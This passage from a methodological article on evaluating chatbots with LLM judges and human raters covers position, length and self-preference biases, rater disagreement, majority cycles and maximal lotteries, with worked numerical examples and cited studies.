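Selecting comparisons for human review by disagreement, narrow margins or low confidence misses errors that the judges all make confidently. The only way to find out how common these errors are is to have people judge a random sample of the undisputed items. Atasoy and colleagues reviewed only disputed summaries, so their corrected benchmark counts any error shared by both models and the original label as a correct answer.

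Reviewing only disputed items can even make a win rate less accurate. Suppose three model judges compare chatbots A and B 1,000 times, agreeing on 700 comparisons and splitting on 300, and each chatbot is truly better in half of each group.

| | Errors favoring A | Errors favoring B | Wins for A before review | Wins for A after review of disputed items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 unanimous verdicts | 60 | 10 | 400 | 400 |
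| 300 disputed verdicts | 30 | 80 | 100 | 150 |
| All 1,000 | 90 | 90 | 500 | 550 |

Before review, the errors cancel out and A's win rate is correct at 50%. A perfect adjudicator then corrects all the disputed verdicts. Correct verdicts rise from 820 to 930, but A's win rate moves to 55% because the remaining errors mostly favor A.

The disputed items would also give a misleading picture of the judges' bias. The judges favored B on those items, so an evaluator who assumed the same bias everywhere would adjust the overall result in A's favor and make the error worse. A random audit of 100 unanimous verdicts should find about ten errors, most of them favoring A. The evaluator could then correct the estimate for the unanimous group and combine it with the estimate for the disputed group, weighting them by their shares of all comparisons, 70% and 30%.

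## How do answer order, length and authorship affect the verdict?

Order, length and authorship can each decide a close comparison, and a larger panel doesn't help when its judges share the same bias. Order is the easiest to deal with, because the evaluator can swap the answers and ask again. Length is harder, because a longer answer may be better, and both human and model judges tend to favor longer answers. Model judges also favor answers from their own or related models, though probably by less than early studies suggested.

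### How voting amplifies a shared lean

Suppose nine judges compare two equally good answers, and each picks the first one 60% of the time, independently of the others. The probability that at least five of them pick the first answer is

Σ C(9, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(9 − k) = 73%,

where k runs from 5 to 9 and C(9, k) is the number of ways to choose k judges out of nine. Three such judges would pick the first answer 65% of the time, and 21 would pick it 83% of the time. The arithmetic is the same as in Condorcet's theorem, with a lean toward the first answer in place of a lean toward the right one. Nine judges who always voted alike would stay at 60%, so the independence that makes a panel more accurate also makes this problem worse.

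If the evaluator averages the nine votes instead of taking the majority, the first answer's share stays at 60%. If each judge sees the answers in its own random order, the bias toward the first answer cancels out, and each answer gets half the votes on average.

Drawing one random order per item for the whole panel is a weaker remedy. It keeps the win rate correct over many items, but the panel still picks the first of two equal answers 73% of the time. Drawing a separate order for each judge also helps when one answer is better. Suppose each judge would pick the better answer 70% of the time without a position effect, and coming first multiplies an answer's odds of being picked by 1.5, as it does for the two equal answers. The majority of the nine judges then picks the better answer 86% of the time if they all see the same order, and 89% if each judge's order is drawn separately.

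Length and authorship don't allow this remedy, because the evaluator can't shuffle which answer is longer or which model wrote it.

### How large is the position effect?

The effect of answer order ranges from almost nothing to severe, depending on the judge and the task. Norman and colleagues showed 21 judges each MT-Bench pair in both orders, so an unbiased judge would choose the first answer half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 were within half a percentage point of that. GPT-5.4 was off by 8.3 points, Gemini 2.5 Flash by 12.5 and Qwen 3 8B by 19.2. The researchers had switched off the models' built-in reasoning, which may have affected the results.

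Asking a judge the same question again doesn't reveal position bias. Qwen 3 8B had the largest position effect of the 21 judges, yet its repeated verdicts were almost perfectly consistent, with a reliability of 0.992.

*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 judges on 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. Each pair was judged in both orders. On average, the judges chose whichever answer came first in both orders 15.0% of the time, and whichever came second 4.2% of the time. GPT-5 leaned slightly the other way, choosing the first answer both times in 1.0% of cases and the second in 6.1%. A judge with no overall lean can still be unstable. Qwen3-32B favored the two positions about equally, but it changed about a third of its verdicts when the answers swapped places.

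The direction of the answer-order effect can change from one task to another. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini preferred the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which used news summaries, GPT-4o-mini chose the same position in both orders 300 times, and 273 of those choices were for the second position. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the same position in both orders 795 times, and 794 of those choices were for the second position, although its position effect on MT-Bench was only 4.1 points. A published figure for a judge is therefore a poor substitute for measuring the effect on one's own task.

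Answer order affects the verdict most when the answers are close in quality, as *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (2023) reported for GPT-4. Ai and colleagues tested eight frontier judges on nearly identical answers and found that swapping the order changed 31% of their verdicts on average.

Random wavering alone can't explain why a judge would change its verdict much more than half the time when the answers are swapped. If a judge picks its preferred answer with probability p each time, independently, its verdict changes with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 50%. If it ignores the content and picks the first answer shown with probability q, its verdict changes with probability q² + (1 − q)², which is at least 50%. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) found a rate of 78.8% for Gemma 2, which is what a judge that ignored the content would produce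 by picking the first answer about 88% of the time. A rate below 50% doesn't rule out a position effect, since a judge may both waver and favor a position.

People seem much less sensitive to order. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) reports a difference of 5.1% between the two positions for human annotators. In *PARIKSHA* (2024), people kept more than 90% of their verdicts when the options were swapped, but so did the model judge. *MTalk-Bench* (2025), which compares spoken dialogues, found almost no position effect in people. The annotators in *PRIMEAPE* preferred answer A in 58% to 64% of their untied verdicts on most criteria, but this could reflect which answers were labeled A as well as the order.

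### Remedies for the position effect

Evaluators usually deal with order effects by randomizing the order or by having the judge compare each pair in both orders. If the verdict changes with the order, the evaluator can record a tie, give each answer half a vote or ask a person. Suppose a judge compares 1,000 pairs in both orders. It prefers A both times on 450 pairs, B both times on 350, and whichever answer comes first on the other 200. Suppose also that a human reviewer would prefer A on 120 of those 200.

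| Remedy | Verdicts for A | Verdicts for B | Ties | A's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judgment in random order | About 550 | About 450 | 0 | About 55% |
| Both orders, changed verdict is a tie | 450 | 350 | 200 | 45%, 55% or 56% |
| Both orders, changed verdict is half a vote each | 450 | 350 | 200 split votes | 55% |
| Both orders, changed verdict goes to a person | 570 | 430 | 0 | 57% |

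Randomizing the order takes half as many judgments as asking twice and gives a fair win rate, but 200 of the verdicts are arbitrary and can't be identified. Recording ties identifies them, but A's win rate then depends on which of the three tie-counting conventions described earlier is used. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) uses a strict version in which a system wins only if the judge prefers it in both orders.

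When a judge's verdict changes with the answer order, counting it as a tie can give a different panel result from counting it as half a vote for each answer. Suppose two of five judges prefer answer A in both orders, one prefers B in both, and two change their verdicts. With half votes, A wins by 3 to 2. If the changed verdicts count as ties, "A" and "tie" get two votes each, so no single verdict has the most votes.

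None of the automatic remedies recovers the preference that the position effect hid. Suppose A is better on 70% of items, and an otherwise perfect judge follows position on 40% of items, regardless of which answer is better. Counting each changed verdict as half a vote for each system gives A a win rate of 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 62%. Dropping the changed verdicts would restore 70% in this example. In practice, verdicts change more often on close pairs, so dropping them can exaggerate the difference between the systems.

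The evaluator can instead estimate each judge's position effect as part of the ranking. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, add a term for each judge to the Bradley-Terry model. When system i comes first, the odds that judge k prefers it to system j are

o(k) × s(i) / s(j),

where s is a system's strength and o(k) is the judge's position effect. When i comes second, the evaluator divides by o(k) instead of multiplying.

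This model can recover a preference that averaging would weaken. Suppose a judge picks the first of two equal answers 90% of the time, so o(k) is 9. If the odds in favor of A would be 3 to 1 without order bias, the judge picks A 96% of the time when it comes first and 25% when it comes second. Averaging the two gives 61%, but the model recovers the 75% that corresponds to odds of 3 to 1. Ai and colleagues use a similar model that also allows ties.

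The order has to vary for this to work, because if A always comes first, its strength can't be distinguished from the position effect. Cai and colleagues tested an unbalanced design on human preference data, with five order-sensitive judges and the order swapped in only 5% of comparisons. A pooled ranking that ignored order predicted human choices much worse than it did with balanced orders. The version with a position term for each judge remained stable, even after the researchers added eight artificial judges that chose by position alone.

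### Do judges favor longer answers?

Model judges and people both often choose the longer answer. In the study by Mikhailov and colleagues, model judges picked it in 64.9% of comparisons and people in 60.2%. On overall quality, the two groups picked the longer answer about equally often when the lengths differed by less than a quarter, but model judges picked it 9.1 percentage points more often than people when it was at least twice as long. *MTalk-Bench* also found a length effect, of 17.3% for model judges and 12.9% for people.

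Norman and colleagues found almost no length effect on MT-Bench, where the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for all 21 judges. They used newer judges and a single set of instructions, either of which could explain the contrast. A raw correlation also doesn't control for quality, so it could be close to zero even if judges favored length, as long as the longer answers were worse.

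The effect of length varies with the task. In *PRIMEAPE*, model judges chose longer answers 6.5 points more often than people did when judging naturalness, but only 1.4 points more often when judging relevance. In Hindi, judges chose longer answers 2.8 points less often than people did, but this reversal disappeared without three judges that often gave unusable verdicts. In *REPA* (2025), a set of Russian comparisons, how often judges chose the longer answer depended on the judge and the type of error they were looking for. In *DeepRepoQA* (2026), which covers questions about code, model scores rose slightly relative to human scores as answers got longer, but length explained only about 3% of the variation in that gap.

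The evidence that the effect varies in size is therefore stronger than the evidence that it varies in direction. Either way, a correction estimated on one task may be wrong for another.

Judges who prefer longer answers are sometimes right. *JudgmentBench* (2026) notes that good legal work often takes more words because it covers unusual cases and finer distinctions. To help separate length from quality, its researchers rewrote the weaker output in some pairs to reverse which one was longer, then had people judge 300 of these comparisons. Such a test is more informative than a correlation between length and preference, but it requires new outputs and new human judgments.

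### Correcting for length

Most corrections use regression. Length-controlled AlpacaEval, which Yann Dubois and colleagues introduced in 2024, estimates how often a system would beat a baseline model if their answers were equally long. The Arena leaderboard, which ranks chatbots by public votes, offers a similar correction called style control, with extra terms for formatting such as headings and lists. In its simplest form, the regression is

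log-odds that A wins = q + c × d,

where d is the difference in length, c is the effect of length on the verdict, and q is A's advantage at equal length. The evaluator estimates q and c from the votes, then sets d to zero to predict the result for answers of equal length.

Suppose A and B answer 1,000 prompts, and one answer is always about twice as long as the other. Let d be 1 when A's answer is longer and −1 when B's is.

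| | Comparisons | Wins for A | Odds for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's answer is longer | 720 | 540 | 3 to 1 |
| B's answer is longer | 280 | 120 | 0.75 to 1 |
| Total | 1,000 | 660 | |

Both rows fit if A's odds of winning are 1.5 at equal length and being longer doubles an answer's odds. A's predicted win rate at equal length is therefore 1.5 / 2.5, or 60%, compared with its raw win rate of 66%.

This prediction is an extrapolation, because no pair in the example had equal lengths. The regression also can't show why longer answers win. If A's answers are longer when they contain more useful material, the doubling partly reflects quality, and the correction removes credit A deserves.

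Human judgments of the same pairs can show how much of the length effect is specific to the model judges, but they can't remove the part that people share. Suppose being longer multiplies an answer's odds of winning by 2 for the model judges and by 1.5 for people. Reducing the models' length effect to the human level gives A a win rate of 64%, not 60%. That is the right target for predicting what people prefer, because their taste for length is part of that preference. But human votes can have the same bias as the models' votes when the goal is to find the more accurate or useful answer.

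People and models may also respond differently to length. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), human and model judges rated how wordy answers were. The models' ratings correlated with actual length at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for people's. This suggests that models track length much more closely than people do, although the judges were rating wordiness rather than quality.

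An evaluator can control for length without regression by comparing only answers of similar length. For each of 300 questions, *RPC-Bench* (2026) selected the three answers closest in length and had people compare them. Matching by length requires no assumption about how length affects the verdict. But it discards many comparisons, and the remaining answers may not be typical of a system that usually writes long ones.

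### Do models favor their own answers?

Many studies find that models favor their own answers, which may be due to bias or to the answers being better. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) notes that an ordinary win rate doesn't separate the two. In *UDA* (2025), judges on one benchmark ranged from underrating their own answers by 38% to overrating them by 90%, relative to other judges. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares each judge's verdicts with those of three outside models, but those models may also be biased.

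Awuni and colleagues separated answer quality from judges' preference for their own model family by having different judges compare the same answers. Models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi families judged pairs of answers to 194 prompts, with each pair shown in both orders. No model judged its own answers, but each judged answers from other models in its family. Qwen's answers received 62.0% of the votes from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the other three judges, a lift of 7.6 points. Yi's answers received 49.7% from the Yi judge and 42.1% from the others, also a lift of 7.6 points. Gemma's lift was 8.4 points and Llama's was 3.4.

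Simply comparing each judge's verdicts on its own family's answers with its verdicts on other families' answers would give a misleading measure of bias. Qwen would seem biased by 16 points and Yi by none, because Qwen wrote the strongest answers and Yi the weakest.

Familiar wording may explain part of the lift. On average, judges gave each token (piece of text) about twice the probability when the answer came from their own family. Accounting for this reduced the estimated family effect by 61%, although that doesn't prove that familiarity caused it. The 6.7-point average lift may be too low, because verdicts that changed when the answers were swapped counted as half votes. The lift was 21.1 points on pairs where the verdict stayed the same, but those pairs may not be typical.

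Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, used a different control. They took questions on which a judge's own answer was the worse of two and measured how often the judge still voted for it. They then replaced that answer with one from another model that was also worse than the competing answer. A judge that is simply bad at the task should make the same mistake in both cases.

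Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference exceeded this control. Some models still favored their own answers. On a multiple-choice knowledge test, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers 62% of its vote, about 19 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. That figure comes from only 50 questions. Several smaller models showed no self-preference after the same adjustment.

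*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) also found that an apparent self-preference disappeared after the researchers accounted for quality and excluded two judges that barely distinguished good work from bad. By contrast, Mikhailov and colleagues compared judges with people and with unrelated judges, and found that the judges favored related models' answers by 5 to 11 points in nine of 12 pairings. GPT-4o-mini favored its own answers by 10.0 points but marked down the older GPT-4's answers by 7.0.

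These studies suggest that the effect is real for some judges but often only a few points. They mostly tested models that are no longer current, so the size of the effect in the newest judges is uncertain. Even a few points can matter, since the average lift found by Awuni and colleagues was larger than eight of the nine gaps between neighboring systems in the top ten of length-controlled AlpacaEval.

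### Excluding related judges

The simplest protection is to exclude any judge from the same family as one of the systems it compares. In Awuni and colleagues' experiment, a panel with one judge related to one of the two systems reached a different outcome from a family-balanced panel on 18.5% of comparisons.

A model doesn't need to be excluded from judging when it wrote both answers, as when a company compares two sets of instructions for one chatbot. Any preference for its own style should help both answers about equally. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* uses GPT-5.1 to judge answers that GPT-5.1 wrote under different settings, and checks 50 questions with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

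The rule is harder to apply to a leaderboard that includes models from every major company, since it could leave no judges. The evaluator can instead have each judge skip only the pairs that involve its relatives. Different pairs will then have different panels, so the ranking should account for differences between judges. Adding a relative of each system to the panel is less reliable, because the judges may not favor their relatives equally. Company names are also an imperfect guide to which models are related. For example, the Google and Writer models discussed earlier made nearly identical errors.

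### Which corrections come before the vote?

The evaluator should deal with authorship and order before combining the votes, because both problems differ from judge to judge and a majority verdict doesn't show which judges caused them. The evaluator first excludes related judges from each comparison. The remaining judges then see the answers in both orders, or each judge sees them in a separately randomized order, and the evaluator removes each judge's position effect. Cai and colleagues similarly estimate each judge's position effect first, then the preferences the judges share, and finally an adjustment toward human preferences.

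When the goal is a win rate, the evaluator can correct for length after combining the votes. Judges often share a bias toward longer answers, and estimating it once for the whole panel takes less data than estimating it for each judge. The evaluator should average the votes rather than take the majority, which would turn a 60% preference for the longer of two equal answers into a 73% preference. Publishing both the raw and length-adjusted win rates lets readers see how much the result depends on the correction.

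If every item needs its own verdict, the evaluator has to correct for length before counting the votes, which is possible when judges return probabilities. For example, suppose being longer doubles an answer's odds with a particular judge, and that judge gives the longer answer a 60% chance of being better. The correction halves the answer's odds from 1.5 to 0.75, which lowers its probability to 43% and moves the judge's vote to the shorter answer. With plain A-or-B votes, the evaluator can't make this adjustment, but can send close votes won by a much longer answer to a person who checks whether the extra text is useful.

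## What should a panel do when human raters disagree?

What a panel should do depends on why the raters disagree. It should correct mistakes and rewrite unclear questions, but if raters want different things, it should report the split. Any of these causes can produce a 3–2 vote, so the evaluator needs more information than the votes to identify the cause.

### Mistakes, unclear questions and different preferences

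Suppose five people compare two answers to a medical question and split 3–2. Two of them may have overlooked a wrong dose. The instructions may have asked for the "better" answer, which some raters took to mean more accurate and others easier to read. Or all five may have noticed the same things, but two prefer short answers.

If raters disagree because some made mistakes, more votes help, because there is a correct verdict for the majority to find, as in Condorcet's jury theorem. If they disagree because the question is unclear, extra votes only show which reading is more popular, so the evaluator should rewrite the instructions. If their preferences differ, there may be no correct verdict. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) argue in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that this last case belongs to social choice theory, the study of how groups combine conflicting preferences. Methods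 that treat votes as noisy estimates of one truth don't suit this case.

Different preferences appear to be common. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied two large sets of human comparisons between AI answers. Raters disagreed about the winner on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, leaving out pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference. The researchers then assigned causes to a sample of the disputed pairs, often more than one per pair. These were the most frequent:

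| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the answer | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt with several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

The researchers assigned these causes themselves, so they may have counted some careless votes as disagreements about style. An evaluator can check by sending disputed pairs back to the same raters with clearer instructions. Votes based on carelessness or misunderstanding should often change, while those based on real preferences should mostly stay the same.

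Dropping raters who disagree with the rest is riskier. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* left out one of six annotators, whose agreement with the others was 0.49, compared with 0.56 among the other five. That annotator may have been careless, or may have been the only one with a less common taste.

### When more than one verdict is defensible

A single rater may also find several verdicts acceptable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, show that forcing raters to choose one can lead an evaluator to select the wrong model judge. Here is an invented example in which 100 people rate two chatbot replies:

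| | Accept only "toxic" | Accept only "not toxic" | Accept either | Forced to choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply 1 | 35 | 65 | 0 | 35 toxic, 65 not toxic |
| Reply 2 | 5 | 35 | 60 | 35 toxic, 65 not toxic |

If the 60 undecided people split evenly, both replies get the same forced choices. But 35 people would accept "toxic" for the first reply and 65 for the second, so a company that removes replies when at least half of raters would accept "toxic" should keep the first and remove the second. Guerdan and colleagues prove that an evaluator can't recover this difference from any number of forced choices unless the instructions specify how to handle such cases.

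The same problem affects the choice of judge. A model and a group of people may consider the same ratings acceptable for a reply, but when forced to choose one, the people may lean toward "toxic" and the model toward "not toxic", which lowers their measured agreement.

Under the proposed alternative, raters mark every answer they find acceptable. For each possible answer, the evaluator compares the share of people who accept it with the share of the model's repeated runs that accept it, then averages the squared differences. For the second reply, people accept "toxic" 65% of the time and "not toxic" 95% of the time. A model that accepts them 60% and 90% of the time would be very close to the human raters.

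Guerdan and colleagues tested eight models on 11 rating tasks, such as judging toxicity and factual consistency. On toxicity, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first by forced-choice agreement and Mistral Small ranked seventh. When the researchers used all the answers raters considered acceptable, Mistral Small ranked first, and Claude's decisions about what to filter out were 30% less consistent with people's. On the fluency of summaries, choosing a judge by one forced-choice measure added 28 points to the error in the estimated share of fluent outputs. Collecting both kinds of rating for a small subset (100 paired ratings) worked almost as well as having full information.

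The researchers had real forced choices from people but no data on every answer those people would accept. They therefore modeled how often people would also have accepted the other answer, using the range they had measured in the models. The tests show that the problem can be severe, but not how severe it is with real raters.

For pairwise comparisons, the simplest remedy is a tie option with a definition, such as "choose a tie if you would accept either answer as the better one". If the evaluator has only forced choices, Guerdan and colleagues recommend comparing the full distribution of answers instead of the majority label. They suggest the measure

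Σ h(x) ln(h(x) / m(x)),

where h(x) is the share of people who choose answer x and m(x) is the model's share. It heavily penalizes a model that almost never gives an answer many people choose.

### How models vote when people split

A panel of models can hide a disagreement among human raters if its scores favor one side. In the Thai bar-exam study, *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, the examiners split because the grading rules don't cover an answer that reaches the right conclusion but omits the decisive section of the law. One examiner treated the reasoning as unusable, while the other two called it good. Three leading models identified the omission but still gave the contested answers 5.5 to 7 points out of 10. Of the four models whose scores did not align with those of the two lenient examiners, three scored between the two camps, and only GPT-5.4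 Nano came near the strict examiner, with an average of 2.3.

Over all 15 answers, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.77 among the three leading models and 0.36 among the examiners. Without the three contested answers, the figures were 0.79 and 0.73. The models agreed more with each other mainly because they did not split on the contested answers as the examiners did. An evaluator who picks the judge that agrees best with the average examiner would tend to reject any judge that shares the strict reading.

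The evidence is limited to three answers to one question and a single strict examiner. The examiner's strictness may reflect an approach shared by other graders or only a personal habit.

It is worth giving model judges an "unknown" option, but the evaluator should check whether they use it on the items that divide people. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026), models chose "unknown" or "hard to say" more often on questions where three human annotators disagreed. But Zhang and colleagues found that model judges consistently named a winner even when people were divided. These verdicts penalized chatbots that asked for clarification or refused a request that only some users considered unsafe.

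### Same observations, different priorities

Two judges can notice the same differences between two answers and still disagree about which is better. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 21 model judges compare 50,013 pairs of answers overall and on 87 attributes such as clarity and detail. Two judges agreed on 91.9% of the attribute comparisons when they chose the same overall winner, and still agreed on 85.9% when they chose different winners.

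In one case, 19 judges split 11 to 8 between two home-workout plans. All 19 found plan B more specific, and all 18 judges with a stable view found plan A more insightful. The panel apparently disagreed about which quality mattered more.

Cao and colleagues describe each judge's priorities with a weighted sum:

log-odds that A wins = b + Σ w(k) d(k),

where b is a constant, d(k) is 1 if A has more of attribute k and −1 if B does, and w(k) is the weight of that attribute. Suppose b is zero and only insight and specificity matter. A judge with a weight of 0.8 on insight and 0.5 on specificity would choose plan A 57% of the time. Swapping the weights would reduce that to 43%.

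Seven people showed a similar pattern on 21 hand-picked cases, with 92.8% agreement on attributes and 57.6% on the winner. But different priorities don't explain all of the disagreement, because when model judges chose different winners, they agreed only 64.2% of the time about which answer was more factually accurate, a question that usually has a right answer. The 85.9% figure also leaves out two judges with severe position effects and attribute comparisons that changed with the order of the answers.

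Fitting new weights to reference labels raised the judges' average agreement with those labels from 66.5% to 72.0% on held-out pairs. The evaluator still has to decide whose labels to use. Ge and colleagues proved that a similar single weighted score, fitted to the votes of people with different priorities, can rank B above A even when they all prefer A. Fitting separate weights for each group of raters would reduce this risk.

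People and models can also have different priorities. Sun and colleagues identified 37 pairs of data analyses in which all three model judges found one analysis more correct and the other's figures better. The models chose the more correct analysis 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 40.5% for users. We can't tell from the votes whether users missed the errors or knew about them and cared more about the figures. The models may have given the better verdict if users missed the errors, but they misjudged users' preferences if users knew.

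### How a majority can go in circles

With three or more systems, a group can have inconsistent preferences even if each of its members is consistent. Suppose three voters rank three chatbots:

| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

When three voters compare chatbots A, B and C, A can beat B by two votes to one, while B beats C and C beats A by the same margin. Whichever chatbot the evaluator declares best, two of the three voters prefer another. This is a majority cycle, and more careful voting would not remove it.

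If three voters rank three options at random, the chance of a cycle is 1 in 18. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) uses this figure to show that a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of options grows. With 30 options, the chance is at least 43%.

Real preferences are not random, and a cycle need not affect first place. In *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026), GPT-4 beat every other selected Chatbot Arena model head to head, making it a Condorcet winner. In *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023), Lanctot, Larson and colleagues found a cycle among low-ranked Chatbot Arena models. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) reports cycles in 51 of 57 subjects on a knowledge test, but the voters there were measures such as accuracy and running time, and a subject counted if any three of them produced a cycle.

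A Bradley-Terry ranking can't show a cycle, because it gives each system a single strength. In the three-voter example, each chatbot wins half of its votes, so the model gives all three the same strength and predicts an even split for every pair, even though every pair has a two-to-one winner. Publishing the win rate for each pair alongside the ranking would reveal the cycle.

### The same ranking for different electorates

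Even a full table of win rates can hide a large minority. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with six models, a to f, and two groups of users. In the first group, 60% of users rank the models a, b, c, d, e, f, and the other 40% rank them in reverse. The second group has ten different rankings, each held by 10% of its users.

In both groups, every model beats each later one in the alphabet by 60% to 40%. Bradley-Terry therefore ranks them from a to f both times, but the top three serve the two groups very differently:

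| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Users whose favorite is a | 60% | 50% |
| Users whose favorite is b | 0% | 30% |
| Users whose favorite is c | 0% | 20% |
| Users whose favorite is f | 40% | 0% |
| Users with their favorite in the top three | 60% | 100% |

For 40% of the first group, the top three models are the three they like least. No analysis of pairwise win rates could reveal this, because the rates are identical across the groups. To detect it, the evaluator needs several votes from each person and a record of who cast each vote.

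Haghtalab and colleagues propose a test called local stability. A top-k list fails if more than 1/k of users prefer the same outside model to everything on the list. In the first group, 40% of users prefer f to all of the top three, which exceeds the limit of one third. Replacing c with f would fix this.

The researchers also simulated users from LMArena data (formerly Chatbot Arena), with preferences clustered by type of prompt. The Bradley-Terry top five failed the test when users within a cluster had similar tastes, while the researchers' own rankings always passed. Their mathematical guarantee is much weaker than these results. It allows a top-k list to leave out a model that a fraction of roughly 16/k of users prefer to every model on the list, so it guarantees nothing for lists of 16 or fewer. The method also has to choose which models each user compares, so it can't rerank old votes.

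### Maximal lotteries

When a majority cycle leaves no clear winner, the choice of voting rule can decide the result. *Vote'n'Rank* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022) treated the tasks in a language benchmark as voters and applied several rules to the same scores. The human baseline rose by up to 13 places, depending on the rule.

A maximal lottery avoids forcing a cycle into a ranking by giving each system a probability. Let M(i, j) be the share of votes for i over j minus the share for j over i. The probabilities p must satisfy

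Σ p(i) M(i, j) ≥ 0 for every system j,

so that a system drawn from the lottery wins at least half the time, on average, against any fixed opponent. In the three-voter cycle, each chatbot gets one third. If one system beats all the others, it gets everything. Lanctot and colleagues turn lotteries into tiers by removing the systems with positive probabilities and repeating the calculation for the rest.

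The lottery can change sharply when the mix of voters changes slightly. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two language groups. Both groups prefer A to B and B to C, each by 80% to 20%. By the same margin, English speakers prefer A to C and Spanish speakers prefer C to A. If 51% of votes come from English speakers, A narrowly beats C overall and the lottery always picks A. At 49%, C narrowly beats A, and the lottery gives A and C a 49.5% chance each and B a 1% chance.

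The robust version chooses the probabilities that give the highest worst-case win rate over a range of possible voter mixes. If any mix is possible in this example, the robust lottery gives A a probability of two thirds and B one third. Its worst-case win rate is 40%, compared with 20% for A alone, which loses badly to C among Spanish speakers. The lottery includes B because B beats C in both groups.

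On LMArena votes grouped by prompt language, the ordinary lottery included only Gemini 2.5 Pro. The robust lottery also included DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4. On held-out votes, it raised the win rate for the worst-served groups and slightly lowered it for the best-served ones. Language mattered for some comparisons, since two randomly drawn language groups favored opposite models 42% to 47% of the time for the five most disputed pairs of models.

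A company that can deploy only one chatbot can't use a lottery directly, but it can treat the systems to which the lottery gives a positive probability as a shortlist and decide how much weight to give its worst-served users.

### Should a model vote on what people prefer?

One objection to model votes is that models don't belong to the population whose preferences the evaluator wants to learn. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) treats raters from outside the intended population as a separate source of bad labels, along with error, ambiguity and subjectivity, and gives AI labels in a study of human preferences as an example. On this view, model votes don't belong in a poll of human preferences, even if they are easier to collect than human votes.

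Models can predict human votes cheaply, which is the case for including them. Split model votes may also help identify contested items, as they did in Nakamura and colleagues' text-classification tasks.

Even an excellent predictor can give the wrong result if the evaluator counts its predictions as votes. Suppose people prefer A to B by 60% to 40% on every item. A model that always predicts the majority correctly would pick A every time, giving A a win rate of 100%. If ten such models join ten people who split 6–4, the vote becomes 16–4, and A's support appears to be 80% instead of 60%.

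A model is therefore more useful for estimating what share of people would choose A, with human votes to check the estimate. The evaluator should keep the model's predictions out of the published human vote. The objection to counting model votes doesn't apply when the question has a correct answer, such as whether a program works, because a vote is then evidence about that answer whether a person or a model casts it.

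The check has to use votes from the right people. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compared three open-weight model judges with the two groups of raters in MultiPref, ordinary crowdworkers and screened experts. All three judges agreed with the crowd majority more often than with the expert majority, by 3.7 to 6.9 points. The gap narrowed to 2.2–4.3 points when the comparison included items on which a judge's verdict changed with the order of the answers.

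### What to report

An overall win rate of 50% between chatbots A and B can mean that raters call nearly every pair of responses a tie, in which case either chatbot will do. It can also mean that all raters prefer A on half the prompts and B on the rest, so a company might use each chatbot for different tasks. Or half the raters may always prefer A and the other half B, which is a reason to let users choose. To distinguish these cases, the evaluator should publish each rater's vote (A, B or tie) on every prompt, identifying raters by anonymous codes.

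The panel should count ties as results, because forcing raters to pick a winner can make them look more divided than they are. The report should also state whether a tie meant "equally good", "either could be better" or "I can't tell", because these call for different responses.

Results for each group of raters matter even when the overall ranking seems stable. Jha examined 2,885 MultiPref items on which the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and the two experts agreed with each other. The two groups chose opposite winners on 9.2% of these items. Some of that disagreement may be ordinary variation between individuals, since the study did not compare two pairs of raters from the same group.

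Both groups produced the same ranking of six models, partly by luck. The two closest models were 0.8 points apart and had a 38% chance of swapping places. With ten models spread evenly over the same range of win rates, there would be an 86% chance of at least one changing position.

An evaluator who must name a single winner should fix the rule for choosing it before anyone sees the votes. Suppose chatbot A wins 70% of comparisons with chatbot B among general users, who cast 80% of the votes, but only 30% among specialists. A wins under majority rule, with 62% of all votes. But a company that wants to avoid serving either group badly has no clear choice, because each chatbot wins only 30% of comparisons in its weaker group.

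## How many human judgments does a comparison need?

Having one person compare the outputs for each of 200 random prompts measures a win rate near 50% to within about seven percentage points. Adding a model judge reduces the number of human judgments needed for that precision, but by a smaller percentage than its rate of agreement with people. A judge that agrees with people 80% of the time can reduce the number by at most about a third, and halving it requires agreement above 85%.

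These savings come from statistical correction, which uses human judgments of a random sample to remove the model's average error from the overall result.

### A worked correction

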